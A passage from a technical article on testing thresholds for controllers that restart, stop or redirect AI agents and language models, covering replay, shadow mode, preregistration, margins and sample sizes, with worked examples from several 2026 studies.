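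The same reasoning applies to other interventions. Let π be the share of failures, B the benefit of catching one, and C the harm of a false alarm. The best threshold maximises π·B·τ − (1 − π)·C·φ, and it also maximises balanced accuracy when C/B = π/(1 − π). This ratio is 1 if half of all runs fail and one ninth if a tenth do, which is the nine-to-one weighting from the earlier example. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* criticises the index because the ratio it implies depends on how common the condition is. If an agent improves from failing half its runs to failing a tenth, the implied ratio falls ninefold, although a false alarm may do as much harm as before.

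A team that can estimate C/B can include it in the sweep. *Estimating the optimal threshold for a diagnostic biomarker* gives a generalised Youden index, sensitivity + R × specificity, where R = (C/B)·(1 − π)/π. For a restart, C/B is (1 − p)/p. With q = 0.5 and p = 0.25, R is 3, and the team's best threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.7. For the two normal distributions used earlier, it rises from 1.0 to 1 + ln(3)/2, or about 1.55, which lowers sensitivity from 84% to 67% and raises specificity from 84% to 94%.

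If the score is a calibrated probability, meaning that 30% of the cases given a risk of 30% turn out positive, the costs determine the threshold without any sweep. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, give the rule as

threshold = C / (C + B).

Their example is a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They put the harm of unnecessary surgery at 5 and the benefit of detecting a cancer at 80, both measured as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness. The threshold is then 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. In their data, a threshold of 31% gave the fewest misclassifications.

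| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 98% | 61% | 0.795 |
| 31% | 88% | 85% | 0.865 |

With cancer in 41% of the patients, as in these data, classification errors would lead to about 18 deaths or severe illnesses per 1,000 patients at the 6% threshold and about 44 at the 31% threshold, even though the 6% threshold looks 7 points worse.

For restarts, C = 1 − p and B = p, so the rule is to restart when the predicted chance of failure exceeds 1 − p, which is when continuing is less likely to succeed than starting again. The team's stagnation score is not a probability of failure, so the team would have to calibrate it first. Reliable cost figures are also rare, and Wynants and colleagues recommend reporting a model's performance at several thresholds that cover a reasonable range of costs.

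### What replay can compute

A controller that only stops runs is the easiest kind to replay. The team finds the turn at which the controller would have stopped the run and checks what the agent had achieved by then. The replay is exact if the score at each turn uses only information available by that turn and the records contain the result the agent would have submitted. A score that divides by the run's final length fails the first condition, because that length isn't available until the run ends.

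*GainCtrl* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) replays a controller on recorded runs of agents that get up to 15 attempts at a task and keep the best result. The controller predicts how much an attempt could still improve on that result and ends the attempt when the prediction is too low. The score for a stopped attempt depends on the environment. A simulated science laboratory gives the partial score at the moment of stopping, while a simulated shop counts only purchases the agent has already submitted.

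After each stop, the replay continues with the next recorded attempt at the same task. That attempt can stand in for a restart, provided that the restart begins from the initial state and carries nothing over from the stopped attempt. Zhao and colleagues recorded 15 attempts at each of 200 test tasks for every combination of three models and three environments, and averaged each task's results over 60 orderings of its attempts.

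Jain and Vedam use the same principle to replay restarts after a fixed number of calls. Suppose that 20% of fresh attempts at a task succeed within 6 calls and 40% within 12. With a budget of 30 calls and a restart every 12, the agent gets two attempts of 12 calls and one of 6. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.4)² × (1 − 0.2) = 0.71.

A team with only one recorded run per task has no second run of the same task to substitute for the restarted run, and using a run from another task brings back the pooling problem.

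Most other interventions, such as giving the agent a hint, changing its prompt, summarising its context or keeping its edits, leave the agent in a state that occurs in no old run, so any replay has to assume what happens next. For example, counting every correctly flagged failure as a rescued run sets p to 1. This would credit the team's controller with a gain of 40 points even though no run had been restarted.

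Records made while a controller was active have a related problem. If the controller stopped runs at a threshold of 0.5, the team can work out what a threshold of 0.4 would have done, because no run would have lasted longer than it did. The team cannot do the same for 0.6, because nobody knows how the stopped runs would have continued.

When a run ends at a limit on calls or time, its eventual outcome is also unknown. An attempt without a solution after 30 calls might have succeeded on the 31st. Statisticians call such a record right-censored. The attempt counts as a failure under a 30-call limit, but not necessarily under a higher one. Jain and Vedam therefore never replay a cutoff beyond the horizon they observed. They treat attempts that ended early through repeated formatting errors differently, because those attempts were over and their unused calls could go to a new attempt.

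Jain and Vedam illustrate the difficulty with two imaginary agents. One always succeeds on the call just after the cutoff. The other succeeds on its first call with probability p and otherwise never. With one call left, the controller should let the first agent continue and restart the second, but their unfinished attempts can look the same. Without further information, any rule, even a randomised one, loses at least p/(1 + p) of success probability with one of the two agents, which is a third when p = 0.5.

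Even an exact replay can overstate how well the chosen threshold will perform on new tasks. Zhao and colleagues picked the threshold that used the fewest tokens among those that lost at most 2% of task quality on validation tasks. With all 15 attempts allowed, the loss on the test tasks exceeded 2% in six of the nine combinations of model and environment, and the largest loss was 4.5%. Selecting a threshold this way can make its validation results too optimistic, as a sweep can, though chance differences between the validation and test tasks may also have contributed.

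### Halting a model early

Three studies from 2026 combined replay or logging with at least some live runs. In *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, Pagadala (2026) studied a language model that passes its input through the same block of layers four times. Its controllers, called halting policies, decide after each pass whether to answer a multiple-choice question or continue to another pass. Pagadala ran every question through all four passes, stored the intermediate results, and computed where each policy would have stopped and whether the answer there was correct.

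Pagadala checked this replay by running three policies with real early stopping on 600 development questions. The real runs matched the replay on the stopping point, the chosen answer and its correctness in all 1,800 combinations of policy and question. For any one policy, zero disagreements in 600 questions means, with 95% confidence, that the disagreement rate on similar questions is below about 0.5%.

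A stricter check required the policies' scores to match bit for bit, and it failed on one of the three benchmarks. The scores differed by at most 0.00000016, and no decision changed. When Pagadala ran 20 questions from that benchmark five times each, 16 showed small numerical differences between repeats. These differences disappeared under a deterministic setting. Such differences could change a decision if a score fell extremely close to the threshold.

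The amount of computation saved is less certain than the answers. Pagadala estimated it by counting each skipped pass as a quarter of the work and did not measure running time on the test set. The built-in exit rule in the model's released code still runs all four passes, so it saves no computation.

Exact replay did not prevent optimistic estimates here either. Pagadala first chose settings that lost at most 1 point of accuracy on development questions. On a sealed test set, five of the six chosen settings lost more than 1 point, and the worst lost 1.57. A stricter rule also required an upper confidence bound on the loss to be at most 1 point. All the settings chosen under this rule met the limit on the test set, but their savings were smaller.

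### Stopping attempts during training

*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) used a controller while training an agent by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts each customer-service task 16 times, and training strengthens the behaviour in attempts that earn more reward than the others. The controller compares an unfinished attempt with labelled successes and failures at the same task. When it is confident enough of the outcome, it stops the attempt and uses the predicted outcome as the reward.

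Gill and colleagues first replayed the controller on completed attempts from three ordinary training runs. Labelled examples collected before training worked much better than examples gathered during it, saving 47.5% of the computation rather than 24.5% at a prediction accuracy of 84%. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the predicted rewards were on average 0.04 too low. The researchers considered this error small enough to run the controller live without a correction.

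They then trained agents under each of six settings three times. Some settings exempted four attempts per group from stopping. The agent solved 20.8% of the test tasks before training.

| Labelled examples | Confidence threshold | Exempt attempts per group | Computation saved | Test tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controller | – | – | – | 35.0% |
| Gathered during training | 0.8 | 4 | 10.1% | 35.6% |
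| Gathered during training | 0.7 | 4 | 25.3% | 32.2% |
| Gathered during training | 0.7 | 0 | 35.5% | 32.8% |
| Gathered during training | 0.65 | 0 | 43.0% | 30.8% |
| Collected beforehand | 0.8 | 0 | 47.3% | 31.9% |
| Collected beforehand | 0.7 | 0 | 63.0% | 28.3% |

The live runs confirmed the advantage of examples collected beforehand. At a threshold of 0.7 with no exempt attempts, the controller saved 63.0% of the computation with these examples, compared with 35.5% with examples gathered during training. But five of the six settings produced a weaker agent than training without the controller. The replay could not have measured this effect because it used attempts by agents that had learned from true rewards throughout. In a live run, a wrong reward changes what the agent learns and therefore its later attempts.

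Gill and colleagues emphasise the setting that saved 47.3%, because its success rate was within one standard deviation of the baseline. With three training runs per setting, the standard error of the 3-point difference from the baseline is also about 3 points, so the result is compatible with no loss or with a loss large enough to matter. The setting that saved 63.0% lost almost half of the improvement from training, which is harder to attribute to chance.

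### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a controller runs alongside the live system and only logs what it would have done. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) used shadow mode to test a program from the UK AI Security Institute that ends a language model's evaluation once the estimated score is precise enough. In nine test settings, each with about 2,000 planned trials, the program logged where it would have stopped while the evaluation ran to the end.

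Pilditch could therefore compare the score at the stopping point with the full score from the same run. Stopping would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials. The two scores differed by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1. A stricter test that paired the scores item by item was inconclusive in three of the nine settings, but the pooled difference was close to zero.

Pilditch also reports two comparisons with live stopping. In the first, the stopping point in shadow mode was trial 247, but the live evaluation ended at trial 259 because some trials were already in progress when the program triggered the stop. In the second, the runs stopped at trials 20 and 31 of 250, with scores of 7.536 and 7.568 out of 10. The model had given different answers in the two runs, so their stopping points need not match. There are only two pairs, but they show that a live controller can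 act later than the stopping point in its log, even under the same rule.

The restart team could learn three of the four quantities in the formula for G by using shadow mode on new runs. Every run continues to its natural end, so the team learns q and can compare each alarm with the outcome to estimate τ and φ for the current agent. It does not learn p from the flagged runs, because none of them is restarted.

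Once the controller is on, the team observes what happens after a restart but no longer knows which of the restarted runs would have succeeded without one. It can estimate the success rate without restarts by ignoring a random half of the alarms. Suppose the alarm sounds in 50% of runs, and 40% of the restarted runs succeed, compared with 20% of the flagged runs that continue. Acting on every alarm would then raise the overall success rate by 0.5 × (0.40 − 0.20), or 10 percentage points, compared with never restarting. This estimate does not depend on the independence assumption, and the method works equally well for a hint, a changed prompt or a restart that keeps the agent's edits.

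## Controller settings tested on new runs

After the team freezes its threshold at 0.6, it can test that threshold on runs generated afterwards. How new these runs are depends on the tasks. If the agent repeats the archived tasks, only the chance variation is new. The agent can also attempt tasks the team held back from an old benchmark, or tasks from a source the team has never used. Each step away from the archived tasks tests more of what may change after deployment.

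### A restart cutoff of 16 calls

Jain and Vedam's restart rule uses the number of model calls as its score. At the cutoff, it restarts an unsolved attempt from the original code, within a total budget of 30 calls. The tasks are bug reports from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Hidden tests check the code after every action, so the researchers know which call first produced a success in each attempt.

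They began with 70 runs, in which two models, Luna and DeepSeek, each attempted seven tasks five times. They replayed these runs with every even cutoff from 4 to 30, where 30 means never restarting. They selected for success rate rather than balanced accuracy, but the selection problem is the same as in the team's sweep, because they compared 14 settings on the same 35 runs for each model.

For Luna, the cutoffs from 16 to 20 shared first place, with a success rate of 85.14% against 82.86% for never restarting. The entire gain of 2.29 points comes from one failed attempt. Luna solved the task in question four times out of five, in at most 9 calls, and the fifth attempt was still unsolved at call 16. A restart there leaves 14 calls, and four in five fresh attempts at that task succeed within 14 calls. With seven tasks and five attempts at each, the gain is

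1/7 × 1/5 × 4/5 = 0.0229.

When the researchers resampled the tasks and attempts, only about half of the resamples showed any gain.

The same cutoff would have lowered DeepSeek's success rate from 68.57% to 26.29%, a loss of 42.29 points (95% interval 17.71 to 69.14). DeepSeek succeeded in 24 of its 35 attempts, against 29 for Luna, but many of DeepSeek's successes came after call 16, and its best cutoff was 30.

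The initial runs had already given reason to doubt Luna's cutoff too. Jain and Vedam chose the cutoff on six tasks and applied it to the seventh, repeating this for each task, and the success rate was 7.31 points lower than without restarts. All of that loss came from one task, which Luna always solved but needed 8 to 16 calls to finish. The cutoff chosen on the other six tasks was 10 calls, and repeated attempts of that length would solve this task only 48.8% of the time.

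Jain and Vedam then fixed the cutoff at 16 and collected 60 new Luna attempts on 12 unseen tasks. They chose the first seven tasks by highest issue number. Luna solved all of those early, so they added five harder ones.

| Tasks | Attempts | Restart at 16 | Never restart | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial 7, used to choose the cutoff | 35 | 85.14% | 82.86% | +2.29 (0.00 to 6.86) |
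| 7 new tasks, chosen by number | 35 | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |
| 5 new tasks, chosen for difficulty | 25 | 0% | 4% | −4.00 (−16.00 to 0.00) |
| All 19 | 95 | 68.21% | 68.42% | −0.21 (−4.21 to 2.53) |

The last row overstates how well the cutoff works because it includes the seven tasks used to choose it. On the 12 new tasks alone, the average change is a loss of 1.67 points, which comes from one attempt that succeeded at call 23.

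The cutoff had little chance to help in either group of new tasks. In the first group, every attempt had succeeded by call 15, so the rule never acted. In the second, all 25 attempts were still unsolved at call 16, so they provided no evidence that a fresh attempt could succeed within 14 calls. Even an alarm with perfect foresight would have gained nothing at call 16 in either group. The new runs therefore did not confirm the gain, but they hardly tested the cutoff on tasks of medium difficulty like the original task. The interval for all 19 tasks still includes a gain of 2.29 points.

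Jain and Vedam used new runs and tasks but computed the restarts by replay. The 60 attempts cost $1.14 in model fees, so expense is a poor reason to skip new runs with an agent like this one.

### Too few attempts to certify a decision

Jain and Vedam also tested whether their data could show, for any individual decision, whether restarting or continuing was better. They compared the two actions at six decision times for each of 26 combinations of task and model. At least one attempt was still running in 103 of these 156 comparisons. For those, they computed confidence intervals for the success rates of both actions, wide enough that all the intervals would contain the true rates simultaneously with 95% confidence. An action would be certified as better only if its interval lay entirely above the other's, which happened in none of the 103 comparisons.

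With at most five attempts on each side, none of them could have. If all five attempts succeed, the lower limit of the interval is

(0.05/624)^(1/5) ≈ 0.15,

and if all five fail, the upper limit is about 0.85. Even the most lopsided result possible would leave the two intervals overlapping. At least 14 attempts per side would be necessary, with nothing but successes on one side and nothing but failures on the other. The count of zero in 103 therefore reflects the sample size and is no evidence about restarting. Jain and Vedam acknowledge that five attempts are too few for this procedure, which they designed after seeing the data.

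### A reset that cured only the symptom

In another of Jain and Vedam's experiments, the controller did act on live runs. On four of the hard tasks, long attempts often ended because the model sent three invalid replies in a row. At that point, the controller kept the edited code, discarded the conversation, and restarted the model with a short summary of the repository's state. Before collecting data, the researchers set the conditions for a larger trial. The reset had to raise the success rate by five points or rescue two attempts, and it could raise the average cost by no more than 20%.

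The test compared 20 attempts with the controller and 20 without it, all new runs of previously used tasks. Invalid replies ended 90% of the attempts without the controller and none of those with it, although the controller had to intervene in 18 of the 20. But the attempts with resets solved no tasks, compared with one success without them, and cost 56.7% more on average, because each attempt that was reset went on to use up its remaining calls. There were too few successes to rule out a modest benefit, but judging the controller by how many attempts ended in invalid replies would have been misleading.

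### A test set that stayed closed

Chen (2026), in *Resample or Reroute?*, studied a controller with a different choice. A language model writes a program, and the program passes a set of basic tests that miss some errors. A second attempt might fix a hidden error, and the controller can ask the same model again (resample) or ask a different one (reroute). Earlier versions of the paper replayed stored answers from eleven models and drew broad conclusions about learned routing and the best trade-offs between cost and accuracy. The third version withdraws those conclusions and sets three conditions, called gates, that a controller must pass in order:

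1. Some of the wrong answers that the basic tests accept are recoverable by a second attempt.
2. The data for fitting the controller contain enough cases where only resampling helps and enough where only rerouting helps.
3. On held-out data, the controller beats the better of the two fixed actions, using only information available before the choice.

All three must hold for the same kind of case. If a gate fails, the study ends there, and a team should use a fixed action or none.

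Chen tested the first gate on 152 short programming problems, with two models each making ten attempts per problem. In 198 of its 1,520 attempts, the larger model wrote a program that passed the basic tests but failed the fuller ones. A single attempt by the smaller model would have solved about a fifth of these, raising the success rate by 2.59 percentage points (95% interval 1.62 to 3.66). In a comparison added later, rerouting to the smaller model recovered 2.50 points and another attempt by the larger model recovered 2.04, so making a second attempt matters more than which model makes it.

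The second gate came from an uninformative experiment on another benchmark, LiveCodeBench. Chen fitted four controllers with increasing amounts of information and evaluated them on a sealed test set. All four scored exactly the same as always resampling, because none of them ever chose to reroute. The fitting data contained 66 accepted programs that were wrong, and neither action fixed any of them, so the controllers had no examples from which to learn when rerouting is better. Their equal scores therefore do not show whether the information was useful. The sealed test set, however, contained five cases that only one of the two actions fixed.

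Before fitting anything on a third benchmark, BigCodeBench, Chen therefore preregistered a requirement that each action be the only one that worked in at least 25 cases from at least 20 tasks. The models produced new runs on 483 tasks set aside for fitting. The basic tests accepted 895 programs, of which 221 were wrong.

| What a second attempt achieved | Cases | Tasks | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
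| Only rerouting fixed the program | 23 | 19 | 25 cases, 20 tasks |
| Only resampling fixed the program | 22 | 19 | 25 cases, 20 tasks |
| Both fixed it | 9 | – | – |
| Neither fixed it | 167 | – | – |

The data fell short of all of these minimums, though only by two or three cases and one task. Chen stopped there, without fitting a controller or opening the outcomes of 211 development tasks and 405 test tasks.

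The exact minimum of 25 cases is arbitrary, and Chen describes it as a chosen standard of evidence. Stopping at 23 was still reasonable, even if 23 cases are hardly worse, because a minimum that is waived whenever the data come close is no longer a minimum. Stopping also gave up little, because even a controller with perfect foresight would have beaten constant rerouting by only 2.3 points on the fitting data, and the unopened tasks remain available for a later study.

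### Why hindsight always finds a gain

Researchers often use hindsight to estimate how much a controller could gain by choosing between two actions. They try both actions on every case, count a case as solved if either action solved it, and compare that total with the number solved by whichever single action did better overall. Chen explains why the difference can be large even if no controller could gain anything.

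Suppose the restart team's agent has a 50% chance of success on a task whether it continues or restarts, the two outcomes are independent, and nothing observable beforehand predicts either one. At least one of the two attempts would succeed 75% of the time, so choosing the better one in hindsight would beat always continuing or always restarting by 25 points. However, no stagnation score could help the controller choose between them in advance.

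Let U₀ and U₁ be the outcomes of the two actions, and let Δ = U₁ − U₀. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the distance between them. Applying this once to the outcomes in each case and once to the two averages, and then subtracting, gives

E[max(U₀, U₁)] − max(E[U₀], E[U₁]) = ½·E|Δ| − ½·|E[Δ]|.

The right-hand side depends on how often the actions disagree and how much better one is on average, but not on what the controller can observe. In the example, the actions disagree half the time and neither is better on average, so the gap is ½ × 0.5 = 0.25.

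In Chen's first benchmark, rerouting solved 1,167 of 1,520 cases and resampling solved 1,153. Rerouting alone solved 55 cases, and resampling alone solved 41. Choosing the better action for each case in hindsight would therefore solve 41 more cases than always rerouting, a gain of 2.70 points. Chen then swapped the two outcomes at random within each case, which makes the actions equally good on average, and still found an average gain of 3.16 points. Two controllers that had to choose without hindsight changed the success rate by 0.00 and −0.20 points compared with always rerouting. The intervals for these changes extend about one point either way, so a small benefit remains possible. A better signal than the ones those controllers used may also exist.

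Both the hindsight gap and the overshoot in a sweep come from taking a maximum over noisy outcomes, but more data does not remove the hindsight gap. In the coin-flip example, the gap stays at 25 points however many runs the team records, because choosing in hindsight means choosing separately for each case.

### Stopping a search early

Luo (2026), in *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, reports a frozen threshold that passed its test. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model looks up documents before it answers. The system, Search-R1, answers questions by searching Wikipedia up to four times. A small judge model scores whether the documents found so far are sufficient, and the controller ends the search once the score reaches the threshold.

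Luo swept thresholds on 100 questions, counting a stop as correct if the model could already give the right answer at that point. Among thresholds that produced at least 10 stops with at least 90% of them correct, Luo chose the one that caught the most opportunities for a correct stop. With that threshold, the controller made 11 stops, 10 of them correct.

The test used 800 reserved questions from HotpotQA, an existing benchmark. Luo required in advance that the 95% interval for the change in accuracy stay above −2 points and that the interval for the change in the number of searches lie below zero. The results met both criteria. Accuracy fell by 0.625 points (interval −1.25 to 0), and the number of searches fell from 2,081 to 2,004, or 3.70%. Luo recorded the complete searches and the answer available at each step before scoring them, so the result appears to come from replay, which is a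 small weakness for a controller that only stops searches.

The share of correct stops fell from 0.91 on the validation questions to 0.62 on the test questions. Luo concludes that the 90% constraint did not hold on the test questions. These may well have been harder, since the system without the controller answered 45% of them correctly, compared with 53% of the validation questions. But the drop could have occurred by chance even if both sets were equally hard. If each stop has a 62% chance of being correct, at least 10 of 11 independent stops will be correct about 4% of the time. Searching over many thresholds makes it more likely that at least one will produce such a result.

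A controller that rarely acts can pass an accuracy test even if many of its stops are bad. This one ended the search early on 69 of the 800 questions, and 27 of those stops were unsafe by Luo's definition. Only six answers changed from right to wrong, and one changed from wrong to right. The first number was low partly because the system would have answered many of the other questions wrongly anyway. The criterion was fairly lenient, since a loss of two points would have meant 16 more wrong answers, equal to almost a quarter of the questions on which the controller acted. The savings are also uncertain because Luo does not count the judge's computation.

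An earlier, exploratory part of the same study shows that a controller can get worse even when its score ranks stopping points better. Training a judge only to answer "sufficient" or "insufficient" raised average precision (a summary of ranking quality) from the untrained model's 0.73 to 0.83. But at a threshold of zero, the trained judge stopped far too often, and accuracy fell from 36.5% to 31.5%.

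### Ending a security investigation

In *HESP* (Liu and Wang, 2026), the controller acted on live runs throughout. HESP is a program that supervises a language model while the model investigates security alerts. The model can consult logs and configuration files, and must then name the cause of the alert. The controller keeps a probability for each of nine candidate causes. In one version, the controller itself ends the investigation when the leading cause's probability reaches 0.8 and a current observation supports that cause. Liu and Wang took the 0.8 threshold from an earlier rule and did not tune it.

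They preregistered four studies, each designed after the previous one. In the third, they predicted that letting the controller choose which logs to consult would help a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The prediction failed completely. The model finished none of its 360 investigations, and at every one of 3,389 decisions it asked for more data. The fourth study therefore let the controller end the investigation, with two main predictions for the same model:

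| Prediction for Llama-3.1-8B | Without | With | Difference (97.5% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting the controller stop raises the share of cases solved | 0.000 | 0.917 | +0.917 (0.79 to 1.00) |
| Letting it also choose the logs raises the share further | 0.861 | 0.917 | +0.056 (−0.07 to 0.18) |

The new runs confirmed the first prediction but not the second. The first was likely to hold, since a simulation without any language model had predicted a result of about 0.9, and Liu and Wang call this endpoint nearly mechanical. The second prediction was the more informative test. The difference was four cases in 72, which is compatible with no benefit or a moderate one.

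The same stopping rule did not help models that could already finish on their own. When the controller chose the logs, the rule lowered their share of solved cases by 1 to 8 percentage points, though these comparisons were exploratory and the intervals include zero. In most of the lost cases, the controller reached the correct cause by ruling out the alternatives, but the study's scoring required an observation that pointed to that cause directly. Two of the larger models solved every case when they could wait for such an observation.

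All the runs in the fourth study were new, but the 24 tasks were the researchers' own and had been used in the earlier studies. Liu and Wang also report that a candidate setting, a more elaborate way of choosing logs that looks two steps ahead, failed a test on a different family of tasks. On the tasks used to develop it, this method beat the simpler one by 17 to 21 points. On the held-out family, with 3,888 runs, it did no better than the simpler method, and with one model it did 12.5 points worse. They kept the simpler method.

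### Diagnosing a new judge

If the restart team replaces the judge model behind its stagnation score, a threshold of 0.6 may no longer mean the same thing. Zhang and Yang's audit, whose thresholds they formalised after some of their data existed, addresses this problem. The old and the new judge score the same 48 research proposals, and the audit applies three rules in order:

- If more than half of the new scores are identical, or the new judge hardly separates sound from flawed proposals, do not use it.
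- If the two judges rank the proposals less consistently than each judge ranks them on a repeat run, score everything again or keep the old judge.
- If the judges disagree on which side of the acceptance threshold more than 10% of proposals fall, recalibrate the scores.

After freezing these rules, Zhang and Yang applied them to two later cases, in which GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4 and a larger DeepSeek model replaced a smaller one. GPT-5.5 graded more strictly than its predecessor and the new DeepSeek model graded more leniently than its own, but both still separated sound from flawed proposals. The audit's result in both cases was a recommendation to recalibrate, which fits a change in strictness without a loss of that ability. The test used new models and scores but the same 48 proposals as before.

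The test covered only part of the audit. Neither replacement had the collapsed scores that the first rule should catch, so the test shows only that the rule did not flag two working judges. It doesn't show whether the rule would flag a broken one. The rule's limit on the separation of sound and flawed proposals also looks fragile. The Mistral model that had inspired the rule gave 93% of a larger set of proposals the same score, far beyond the limit of half. But its separation was 0.24 against a limit of 0.30, and when Zhang and Yang resampled the 48 proposals, the separation limit flagged the model only 51% of the time.

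The study also checked the GPT pair on a larger set of proposals, where the two judges disagreed on 33% of cases, compared with 12.5% in the audit. Recalibration brought this down to 19%, still above the 10% that triggers recalibration. For the DeepSeek pair, the study tested only the diagnosis.

### How new the tests were

| Setting | How the researchers chose it | What was new in the test | Did the controller act? | Result |
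|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart after 16 calls (Jain and Vedam) | Sweep | Runs and tasks | No, replay | Gain did not recur |
| Reset after three invalid replies (Jain and Vedam) | Fixed rule | Runs only | Yes | No more successes, higher cost |
| Choice of second attempt on LiveCodeBench (Chen) | Fitted to data | Runs on a reserved part of an old benchmark | No, replay | Same as always resampling |
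| Choice of second attempt on BigCodeBench (Chen) | Never fitted | Runs for fitting only | No | Stopped before the test |
| Threshold for ending a search (Luo) | Constrained sweep | Runs on a reserved part of an old benchmark | Apparently replay | Passed, but with many unsafe stops |
| Ending an investigation at 0.8 (Liu and Wang) | Carried over | Runs only | Yes | One prediction confirmed, one not |
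| Looking two steps ahead (Liu and Wang) | Developed on one family of tasks | Runs and tasks | Yes | Advantage disappeared |
| Audit of a new judge (Zhang and Yang) | By convention, after seeing data | Judges only | Diagnosis only for one of two pairs | Diagnosis matched |

Three of these settings had done well on the data used to choose or develop them: the 16-call cutoff, Luo's threshold and the two-step method. On new data, each did worse on the measure that had made it look good. Theory predicts such a drop, but three cases are too few to estimate its usual size. The new runs also involved new tasks, so we can't separate the effect of optimism in the original results from that of the change in tasks. As Luo's result shows, a threshold can lose much of its apparent precision and still be useful.

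There is firmer evidence that a setting that suits one model can harm another. The 16-call cutoff made little difference to Luna but lowered DeepSeek's score by 42 points on the same tasks, a drop too large to attribute to chance. In Liu and Wang's study, the stopping rule helped a model that never finished but gave no benefit to models that did. A team that replaces its agent should therefore retest its old threshold, even if that threshold passed a test on new runs with the previous agent.

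This table can't be used to estimate a success rate for controllers in general. All five papers date from 2026, and they cover coding, question answering, security alerts and the grading of proposals, with different measures of success. They also include only cases where researchers chose to freeze a rule, test it and publish the result. Companies have little reason to write about a threshold that stopped working, or about one that works well enough that nobody checks it. The direction of the resulting bias is hard to guess, because a failed replication can support a paper's case that monitors are weak, while a success can support a paper's case for a new controller.

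## What a preregistered validation must fix before deployment

The restart team must decide whether to deploy its controller with a threshold of 0.6. Before collecting the runs that will decide this, it writes a preregistration, a time-stamped record of the design, the analysis and the pass criteria. The record must be specific enough that a stranger could run the analysis and reach the same verdict.

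| Item | What the team registers |
|---|---|
| Rule | Restart from a clean state the first time the five-turn average reaches 0.6. At most one restart per attempt. |
| Versions | Agent, judge model, judge prompt, sampling settings, and a hash of the score code. |
| Tasks | The first 320 eligible bug reports that arrive after registration and have tests the agent cannot see. |
| Exclusions | Reports whose tests do not run on the original code. An engineer checks this before any attempt. Attempts that crash count as failures. |
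| Missing scores | If the judge returns no valid score, the controller reuses the score of the previous turn. |
| Comparators | No controller, and a fixed rule that restarts every attempt still unfinished at turn 20. |
| Design | Each task gets three attempts, one under each rule, in random order. Each attempt has 60 turns, including any restart. |
| Primary outcome | Whether the final code passes the hidden tests. |
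| Secondary outcomes | Number of restarts, total cost including the judge, and the alarm's sensitivity and specificity in attempts without a controller. |
| Verdict | Pass, fail or inconclusive, by the margins below. |
| Stopping | One interim analysis after 160 tasks, then the final one after 320. |
| Amendments | The team lodges a change before anyone sees outcomes it could affect. Later changes are exploratory and cannot alter the verdict. |

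The primary outcome is task success rather than the alarm's accuracy. Comparison with the fixed rule shows how much the alarm adds to simply restarting. The judge still scores every turn in the attempts without a controller, so these attempts also test the alarm in shadow mode.

### Margins and verdicts

A superiority test checks whether the controller beats a comparator. It passes if the whole 95% interval for the difference in success rates lies above zero. A non-inferiority test checks whether the controller is at most slightly worse. It passes if the whole interval lies above −M, where M is the largest loss the team would accept in return for some other advantage.

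The team requires the controller to be superior to having no controller, since one that adds nothing isn't worth maintaining. The controller only has to be non-inferior to the fixed rule, with a margin of 5 points. The fixed rule discards every unfinished attempt at turn 20, including those about to succeed, and the team would give up as much as 5 points to avoid the extra delay.

Choosing the margin is a value judgement, so the team has to do it before seeing results. The margin also has to be small compared with the share of runs in which the controller acts, which the retrieval-stopping study's 2-point margin was not. If the controller acts in 4% of runs, it cannot lower the success rate by more than 4 percentage points. A 5-point margin would then let even the worst possible controller pass, given enough data.

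The controller passes if it meets both requirements. It fails if the upper limit of the interval for its gain over no controller is below 5 points, the smallest gain the team considers worthwhile, or if the whole interval for its difference from the fixed rule is below −5 points. Any other result is inconclusive. The planned intervals are about 12 points wide, too wide for a result to count as both a pass and a fail.

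| Controller minus no controller | Controller minus fixed rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| +9 (3 to 15) | +3 (−3 to 9) | Pass |
| +4 (−2 to 10) | +3 (−3 to 9) | Inconclusive |
| +9 (3 to 15) | −2 (−8 to 4) | Inconclusive, the fixed rule may be better |
| −3 (−9 to 3) | −4 (−10 to 2) | Fail |

Without the inconclusive category, teams tend to read a small experiment that found nothing as proof that no effect exists. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?*, avoided this when studying whether two ways of saving computation in robot control interact. They had registered a rule to run the full experiment only if its confidence interval would be narrow enough to separate the possible conclusions. The interval they projected from a pilot with 16 starting states was too wide, so they did not run the full experiment and called the question open.

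### Sample size

For the alarm's balanced accuracy, the calculation is short. With n independent runs per class, and sensitivity and specificity both at 0.8, the 95% half-width is

1.96 × √(0.08 / n).

Repeated runs of one task provide less information than the same number of runs on different tasks. If each task contributes m runs to a class, and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same task in whether the alarm is right, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)·ρ times what it would be if the runs were independent. With five runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples.

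| Runs per class | Half-width in points, independent runs | Half-width in points, five runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.4 | 21.5 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 9.6 |
| 400 | 2.8 | 4.8 |

The preregistration has to name the resampling unit, because the choice can change the conclusion. In the robot study, Liu and colleagues estimated that a selector with perfect hindsight would gain 1.40 points over choosing actions at random. The interval was 0.31 to 2.60 when they resampled individual states, but it included zero (−0.25 to 3.40) when they resampled whole episodes, each containing several related states. A team that leaves the unit open can pick whichever interval it prefers. The restart team's plan names the task as the unit.

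The comparison of success rates needs more data. Let D be the true difference between two rules, M the margin (zero for superiority) and s the share of tasks on which the two rules give different outcomes. For a 90% chance of passing, the number of tasks is about

N = 10.5 × (s − D²) / (D + M)²,

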